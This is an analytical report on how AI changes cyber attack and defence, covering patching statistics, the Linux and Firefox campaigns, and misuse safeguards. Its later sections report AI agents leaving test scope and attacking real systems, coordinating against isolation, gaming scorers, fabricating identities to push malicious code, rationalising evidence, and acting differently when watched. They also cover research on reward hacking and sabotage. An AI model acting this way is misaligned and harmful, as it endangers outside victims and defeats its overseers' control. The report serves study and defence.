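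One usable flaw can be enough to break into a system, but it isn't always enough to profit from the crime. Once inside, an intruder usually has to look around, gain more permissions and copy out whatever is valuable, and defenders can catch her at any point. If she needs six more steps and each carries a 20% chance of detection, she gets through unnoticed only about 26% of the time.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

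Scholars of international security call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence–defence balance. Rebecca Slayton's 2016 paper *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* argued that cyberspace has no single balance. She proposed comparing what particular opponents could gain with what they must spend, and thought the spending depends mainly on how well people manage complicated technology. Her main example was Stuxnet, a program that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant. It very probably cost the attackers much more than the defenders, though both sides valued the outcome far above either cost. Under her approach, AI matters because it makes skill cheaper, and it may help a browser maker with a security team more than a volunteer who maintains a small project alone.

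Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when both attackers and defenders invest more in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models of invasions and of attacks on flawed software, extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. AI resembles a large increase in effort on both sides, so their result suggests that attackers may gain first and defenders later.

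A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws, each side finds any one of them with probability *p*, and the two searches are independent. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which on average is 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This assumes that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a share *r* in time, attackers can use 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *rp*) flaws:

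| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 80% in time | If they repair 50% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| 30% | 210 | 228 | 255 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 | 375 |
| 70% | 210 | 308 | 455 |
| 90% | 90 | 252 | 495 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better search helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. More generally, the turning point comes at *p* = 1/(2*r*), where *p* is the share of flaws each side finds and *r* is the share of found flaws that defenders repair. If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, attackers keep gaining as search improves, so better models will not eventually make systems safer unless repair also improves.

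If attackers and defenders use similar models, their searches for flaws are unlikely to be independent. Both sides would tend to find the same flaws, which would leave attackers fewer to use. But a larger share of those would be flaws that defenders already knew about and had not yet repaired, so slow repair would matter even more.

### Why attackers may gain first

Potter and colleagues expect AI to favour attackers at first, with the gap narrowing later. An attacker can tolerate an unreliable model, while a defender who installs a faulty patch may take down a service that people depend on. Potter and colleagues also point out that AI had so far done little for the later steps of defence (repair and deployment).

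The industry analyst Fernando Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, doubts that the gap between attack and defence will close on its own. He thinks that attack is easy to train because its success can be tested with little effort, and that defence will lack such a test however capable models become. He therefore expects better models to widen the gap about as often as they narrow it.

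The measures he recommends count against the broadest version of this claim. People can check whether a machine has the latest patch, whether a network blocks the path between two computers, and whether a login method resists phishing. His argument is more convincing for detecting intruders, since a week without alerts does not prove that an intruder would have triggered one.

The best reply to both is that attackers' advantage depends largely on software that people already use. Saxe points out that developers can find and remove flaws in new code before they release it, so users never have to patch them. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure in the end, but warns of a dangerous period first, when people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Searching new code also does little to protect old code that nobody is rewriting.

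### Patching in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing provides the most detailed public record of how quickly flaws are fixed after they are found. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It concluded that checking, reporting and patching flaws now limited progress in security, rather than finding them.

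Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. By May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, about 14%. It gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time still remained. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Maintainers also had so much work that some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

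Later figures help test the first of those reasons. The day after the update, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted Anthropic's May 22 totals for flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) published new totals on November 2. This series excludes the figure of 75 of 530 because it covers only serious flaws.

| Date | Flaws reported | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
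|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch almost tripled. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, maintainers would have repaired only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The 90-day period therefore explains only part of the delay.

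Some reports in the queue don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Outside security firms have reviewed another 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, but by November only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed. It therefore knows of many real flaws that maintainers haven't been told about.

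Delay is also risky because other people may find the same flaws. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, though some may repeat other entries in its own list. If defenders are independently finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models can probably find them too.

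Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports a much lower repair rate. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) sets 217 repairs against 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The ledger also seems to lag behind the dashboard. Between early September and early November, its count of fixes rose by only 15, while the dashboard's rose from 421 to 629. Most of the 37,966 findings had also never reached a maintainer, so no maintainer could have repaired them. The 12% is therefore a better measure of how maintainers respond, while VulnCheck's 0.6% is closer to the share of the model's findings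 that have so far led to a repair.

VulnCheck's criticism is stronger where it concerns the work of judging reports. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic because they did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to judge nine. Reviewing each rejected report takes time that a volunteer could have spent fixing something. Since late October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because they were receiving so many from all sources.

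The security specialist Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without giving details. The ledger partly addresses this objection because it contains a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each finding's details. Outsiders can check the details against the hash once they are published. A match can show that Anthropic did not invent or alter the finding after recording it, but it can't show that the finding was important.

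Flaws get fixed much faster when the people who find them also own the software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used an Anthropic tool running Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These organisations have paid staff and don't have to persuade outsiders to read their reports.

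Better reports may also help. Cornelißen's own small project uses AI to search open-source software for flaws, then checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. He has an interest in presenting his project well, and maintainers who receive eight reports on average have far less to repair than one who receives hundreds. Still, the gap between 80% and 12% suggests that slow patching results partly from how finders work.

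The largest Glasswing figure counts the flaws found but not how many were repaired. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. Anthropic expects the true number to be several times higher because its count comes from a survey of only some partners. Those partners may well have repaired most of the flaws in their own products.

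### The Linux and Firefox campaigns

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an attempt to speed up several steps at once. A group of agents searched the kernel, or core, of Linux for flaws, checked the ones they suspected, tried to exploit them and wrote patches. One run produced working exploits and patches for 948 flaws and cost $1.2 million in model use. The agents found the flaws themselves, but people were already discussing about a third of them in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

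All 948 flaws let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. An outside attacker would first need to get that limited access another way, such as with a stolen password, but could then use the exploits to take over the whole server.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the campaign's cost at about $1,280 per flaw. An attacker with the same model might stop after finding one flaw, while a defender wants to find all 948 and then needs someone to review the patches. If each review took a maintainer two hours, an invented figure, the reviews would take about a working year. Skipping them would be risky, because many patches from DARPA's contest passed the automatic checks but turned out to be wrong. Defenders have to do this work only once, though, and a good patch can protect everyone who installs it. OpenAI reports that Linux maintainers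 are moving quickly.

The number of exploits does not measure how well users are protected. An exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, and the flaw stays dangerous until users install the patch. After that, their safety depends on the flaws that remain, which cannot be inferred from the number of exploits. If maintainers had repaired only the 166 Linux flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, GPT-6 Cyber could still have exploited at least 782 others.

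After Mozilla had repaired those 271 flaws in Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity. Some may be in newer code, but the browser clearly still had serious flaws after the earlier search. Neither program seems to have reached the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory where defenders have found nearly every flaw.

OpenAI also supplied suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), and Mozilla has begun distributing updates. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because one organisation with a security team maintains it and most copies update themselves. A Linux patch, by contrast, has to go through the companies that package Linux and then through administrators, who may hesitate to restart a busy server.

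| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 629 of 5,087 open-source flaws | Patches that maintainers released after a report | How many users installed them |
| 948 Linux exploits | Flaws that the model turned into full control of a machine | How many patches maintainers accepted, and how many flaws remain |
| 81 Firefox flaws | Serious flaws that Mozilla did not know about | How many serious flaws remain |

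### How attackers have used AI

Attackers do not publish their results, so evidence about them comes mostly from companies that investigate incidents. GAO cites such reports on two cases from 2026. In February, an attacker with little skill ran a widespread campaign using several commercial AI services, and used stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory in which AI agents collected techniques from published security research, tried malicious code against different security products and reported which attempts escaped detection.

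The February case fits Zhuo and colleagues' argument that AI relieves attackers' shortage of skilled labour. Basic precautions would have stopped the attack, which did not require an unknown flaw or a model near Astra's level. The June case is more worrying for defenders who rely on detection, because attackers can buy the products their victims use and practise evading them in private.

Attackers also use AI to write exploits for newly published flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026), so defenders need to install patches before those exploits are ready. Epoch AI found that after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws published each month rose to more than 3.5 times the previous record. The rise probably reflects a lot of useful defensive work, but an organisation that installs patches as slowly as before will have more publicly known flaws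 in its systems.

By November, VulnCheck knew of real attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it credits to Anthropic, one in a website publishing system and one in a file-sharing server. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger is smaller than Anthropic claimed. But successful defence could also explain the low number, since many of these flaws became public together with a patch. Attackers may also not need these flaws if stolen passwords still work, and some attacks go unnoticed. The count is good evidence against an immediate wave of attacks through these flaws, but it leaves out flaws that attackers find with their own models, since those would not be credited to Anthropic.

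AI also helps defenders after an attacker gets in, a benefit that patching figures don't measure. Mythos Preview helped staff at a bank, one of the Glasswing partners, stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Hugging Face staff used an open-weight model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events when they investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's model.

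### The two official assessments

The National Academies and GAO both conclude that AI strengthens attack and defence. The National Academies expect attackers to gain more in the near term, because repairing systems is harder to speed up than attacking them. In its highlights, GAO doesn't say which side will gain more. It focuses more on what stops defenders from using AI well, including cost, a shortage of skills, poor data and new weaknesses that the AI tools introduce.

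These conclusions are compatible, and they differ partly because one body was willing to infer more than the other. Both found that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defence, so the National Academies' forecast is a judgement about which kinds of work are easier to speed up. The Glasswing figures support that judgement for open-source software, where fixes have fallen behind the discovery of flaws, but support it less well for companies that patch their own products.

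Organisations tend to check their defences from time to time. The National Academies say that, in the long term, AI could let them continuously search for flaws, repair them, watch for intruders and respond to incidents, using a shared, current picture of their own systems that attackers could not easily match. They expect this transition to take several years and say it depends on investment, better measurement and stronger incentives for security.

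Some of GAO's policy options would slow defenders down. They include requiring a person to approve consequential actions that an AI system initiates, and keeping autonomous AI out of consequential functions until someone has certified it. Such rules are reasonable, since a defensive agent that shuts down the wrong server can do as much harm as an intruder. But attackers do not wait for approval, and the National Academies' hopes depend on defenders acting quickly.

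Maintainers will also soon have less time to repair flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give them 30 days, instead of the usual 90, before it publishes the details of a high- or critical-severity flaw. In May it reported that such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, well within the new limit, but that average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had patched. A shorter limit makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws anyway, and it may push maintainers and their sponsors to act sooner. If they can't, attackers will get the details while the flaws are still unpatched.

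## What offensive training does to a model's own conduct

Attackers and defenders both need a model that will attack the systems they choose. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic that were taking security tests attacked systems nobody had chosen as targets. These incidents raise the question of whether rewarding a model for breaking into practice systems makes it more likely to break into real ones without permission.

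### Ability, recklessness and harmful aims

Suppose an agent has to find a flag on the library's practice site, but the site is down. The agent notices the live site, breaks in and searches the readers' records for the flag. Offensive training makes the agent more capable of this. But an equally capable agent might have reported that the practice site was down, so ability alone does not explain the break-in. The agent was also reckless, because it pursued its task without regard for the harm. Stealing records that its task gave it no reason to take would suggest a harmful aim.

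Reckless agents and agents with harmful aims call for different safeguards. A reckless agent is most dangerous when something blocks its task, so clear limits and a way to give up should help. These measures would do little to stop an agent with a harmful aim, which might wait until nobody was watching.

Break-ins can increase because a model has become more skilled, even if its conduct is no worse. Suppose an agent tries to leave its scope in 100 of 10,000 runs and succeeds in 10 of them. If training made it skilled enough to succeed in half of those 100 attempts, there would be 50 break-ins, although the agent would be no more reckless.

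### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, but the records were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents.

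Many of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaw they were supposed to use. They already had a way to produce correct flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task, which makes this recklessness rather than a misunderstanding. A narrow drive for reward doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

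OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for very long periods, and messages from other agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. Cheating became more common over the training runs for the models involved in the incident, and some of it earned rewards. In one non-security task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the page had no control for this, so the agent took over the machine it was running on. Probing of this kind increased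 during one of the training runs for the model that did most of the damage. That model was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

These findings make the incident look less exceptional than OpenAI's term "outlier scenario" suggests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

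### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reported three incidents in July, after checking about 141,000 test runs, and later found a fourth. A wider search of 481 million records turned up nothing else as serious. All four happened during capture-the-flag (CTF) tests built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left it connected. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

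| Model | What it did | How it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | Explained away signs that it was on the real internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | Concluded that it was in a replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted an account | Assumed that a company with nearly the same name as its target was in scope |
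| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine and read one person's details | Could not end an impossible task, and took other machines for part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It cited recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

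The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. Its answers also varied with who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise.

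Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with small changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility, but no less likely to continue. Only telling it outright that the target was live stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, and acted against it in about 69% of replays. A notice on the target forbidding access cut this to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. When the instructions let the internal model quit without penalty, it always abandoned its task soon after its target went down.

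A model with a harmful aim would have had no reason to take that way out. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence, so recklessness fits these cases much better than malice. The harm to the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted is much the same either way, but recklessness suggests that clearer limits and better training could help.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

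Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 122 attempts at two of AISI's cyber challenges between July 25 and 28, according to the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A faulty setup can't explain them, because AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

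In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

*Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they can do. It suggested five factors that may have contributed to the incident. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, these include the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of an explicit list of forbidden actions. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't excuse the model, because a human tester with the same vague instructions would know not to invent people to deceive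 a stranger.

In August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. This makes it hard to explain the conduct as an honest mistake.

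### Whether offensive training was to blame

None of these explanations involves training on offensive tasks. OpenAI cites rewarded shortcuts and persistence, and AISI cites the conditions of its test. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, though it suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models break out of practice systems more than others. Offensive training still can't be ruled out as a cause, because nobody compared otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

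Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. This would apply to CTF training, where the target is always a practice system and attacking it never hurts anyone. A model could learn from this that targets in general are not real. Anthropic did find training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated, but these were only about 0.025% of all episodes and mostly involved ordinary computer use.

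Anthropic has also tested eight of its models in simulations based on the incidents. In one set, a model could solve a CTF task only by going outside the stated scope, and Anthropic counted severely harmful actions such as planting malicious software or faking an identity. Another set used ordinary programming tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking out of its practice system.

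| Model | Severely harmful action in CTF tasks | Attempt to break out in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, yet both took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.7. Leaving out offensive training is therefore not enough to produce good conduct. Greater ability does not necessarily make conduct worse, since Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved far better in both sets. The figures are too rough for a finer ranking. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation.

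### Narrow training with wider effects

Better evidence would come from changing a model's training and seeing how it then behaves. Researchers have done this for two other kinds of narrow training, and both changed how the model behaved outside the trained task.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of an assistant answering ordinary programming requests with vulnerable code, without telling the user about the vulnerability. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

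In a comparison directly relevant to security training, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no such answers. Because the code was the same in both cases, the model trained on the original examples seems to have generalized from betraying the user.

Research on reward hacking has found a similar effect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned about ways to cheat and was then trained on real Anthropic programming tasks where cheating earned reward. Once it started to cheat, its conduct also worsened in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that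 cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

Anthropic has since connected learned reward hacking to attacks on outsiders. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident and made the exploits easy, so that the result would depend more on a model's willingness to attack than on its skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments encouraging reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%.

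None of these experiments tests CTF training directly. Betley and colleagues' model learned to deceive people who had asked for ordinary help, whereas an agent on a CTF task does what its user asked, on a system it is allowed to attack. The reward-hacking experiments rewarded cheating but included no offensive training. If permission matters as much as these experiments suggest, well-built CTF tasks should be fairly safe to train on, but badly built ones are more worrying because they can reward cheating. A direct test would give one copy of a model CTF training and another the same amount of ordinary programming practice, then compare how often each acted outside its permitted scope.

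### Teaching a model to stay in scope

Impossible tasks show why rewarding only flag capture is a poor way to teach a model to stay in scope. Suppose eight runs attempt a task that has no legitimate solution. Seven give up, and one finds the flag by attacking something out of bounds. Under GRPO, the seven honest runs each get an advantage of −0.38 and the other gets +2.65, so training encourages the out-of-bounds attack. If the reward instead went to runs that reported the task as impossible and respected the limits, the honest runs would each get +0.38 and the other would get −2.65.

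Anthropic trains models on tasks that it has made impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle to an existing task. It rewards a model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few such tasks, and it made one version of the model with them and one without. It kept the version without them because it was unsure of the tasks' quality, had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its staff found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

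A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on more of these tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The Mythos 5 that Anthropic kept averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that training can change a model's conduct, though the scale measures how a model reasons and not how often it attacks outsiders.

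Instructions also help, but their effect can fade quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the step, it stopped in only 40%. OpenAI found that the instructions and tools it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around ExploitGym. A developer who tests a model without those instructions and tools, as OpenAI did in July, therefore sees much worse conduct than most customers would.

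OpenAI has published less about how it teaches models to stay within scope. It says it penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they arose during training on other tasks. GPT-6 Cyber had further training in staying within scope.

### OpenAI's honeypot test

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether this training works. For some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it planted a second flag in the surrounding systems. These systems are honeypots, decoys that are easier to break into than the real target but out of scope. At the highest reasoning effort and without cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs.

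OpenAI ran the same test on its specialised models. GPT-5.6-Cyber left its scope in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. With the safety instructions OpenAI supplies for actual use, GPT-6 Cyber never left its scope.

The improvement is large. Over 10,000 runs, reducing the rate from 5.51% to 0.07% would reduce the number of violations from 551 to about seven. Seven is still a lot if each one is an attack on somebody's system, and OpenAI started more than 10,000 agents on ExploitGym in July. If runs are independent, even 1,000 of them have about a 50% chance of including at least one violation. They may not be independent, since the agents in July drew one another in, so violations could occur in clusters.

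A model that commits no violations in testing may still commit them later. If it took the test 1,000 times without leaving its scope, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Comparing Astra with its specialised variant, GPT-6 Cyber, comes closest to measuring how additional offensive training affects conduct. GPT-6 Cyber's rate was 0.07% and Astra's was zero, but a single run in about 1,400 could account for the gap. OpenAI also published the results two months apart and updated some of its alignment tests in between. The comparison shows no sign of a large harmful effect, but it can't isolate a small one because GPT-6 Cyber learned to attack and to respect scope in the same training.

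### Limits of the honeypot results

The test closely resembles an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to match it, so Astra's result is some evidence that good conduct carries over to a new situation. But the test had only two kinds of planted system, and OpenAI warns that the zero result is only weak evidence about other tasks.

Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Astra often reasoned about whether its honeypot task was deliberately impossible. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore treats the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as weak evidence either way.

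Astra did much worse in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The system card reports that Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

In a group of runs that AISI considered more likely to produce violations, Astra's reasoning always mentioned scope. The model often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

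Other language models simulated the internet in these runs, and Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the network is simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real one. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated, while real machines were installing its package.

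## Whether access can be kept to defenders

A model that always stays within its scope can still help a criminal, because the user sets that scope. A thief could claim to own the library's website and ask for a penetration test. Developers therefore also try to control who can use a model's attacking skills.

### Safeguards against misuse

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also run filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers and can block something the model would not have refused. Identity checks let developers relax the refusals and filters for users they trust. Developers monitor for misuse across many requests, such as a harmful job split into harmless-looking pieces, and can close the account. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its most capable models, covers all four measures.

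Filters can't easily separate attackers from defenders because a security tester and a thief may send exactly the same request. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, which tests models for developers, observe in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026) that the people who ask for such help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. Suppose that criminals send 1,000 of every million security requests. A filter that blocks 95% of the criminals' requests and 5% of everyone else's would stop 950 harmful requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Identity checks help because they add information that the request doesn't contain.

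All these safeguards depend on the company running the model on its own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses most of them once it makes a model's parameters public. A thief who copied a closed model's parameters would escape the same safeguards, so protecting the parameters matters more than any single filter.

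### Three programmes for vetted defenders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give vetted users more access than they give the public. The rules below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Google Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Blue: individuals and organisations. Red: organisations only | Defense Access: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized Access: organisations only | Organisations only, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies |
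| What they can do | Blue: analyse malware, investigate incidents, check patches. Red: advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Defense: analyse malware, respond to incidents, confirm flaws. Red Team: penetration tests and exploit development. Specialized: test critical infrastructure | Authorised attack simulations, malware analysis and taking compiled programs apart to study them |
| What the company checks | Identity, intended use and risk | Photo ID or business registration, plus evidence of offensive work for Red Team Access | Security history and record of ethical work |
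| Who watches the use | OpenAI monitors accounts | Anthropic keeps most members' data so that it can look for misuse | Members must track what their own staff do |

OpenAI has become stricter as its models have improved. In August, Blue members could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's leading general model, without the filters. They now get the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation has Red approval. Blue alone therefore gives members extra freedom mostly on older or cheaper models. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red, though OpenAI planned at launch to admit all Red customers within weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

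Anthropic divides access into tiers by the kind of work. All tiers include its Mythos models, but Defense Access does not cover penetration tests or exploit development. An organisation can have up to 75 people in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, which is for testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Every tier prohibits some requests, including help with extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

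Google gave defenders a new model before the public had any version of it. Fairwind, its programme for defenders, opened on September 3, 2026, with a smaller cyber model and soon had more than 650 member organisations. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that on September 30 Google released Gemini 4 Argon, with the cyber guardrails removed, only to those organisations and its own staff. Criminals therefore have no public version to probe for ways past the safeguards. But the restriction also shuts out customers who only want help with ordinary programming, so a company that sells models is unlikely to maintain it for long.

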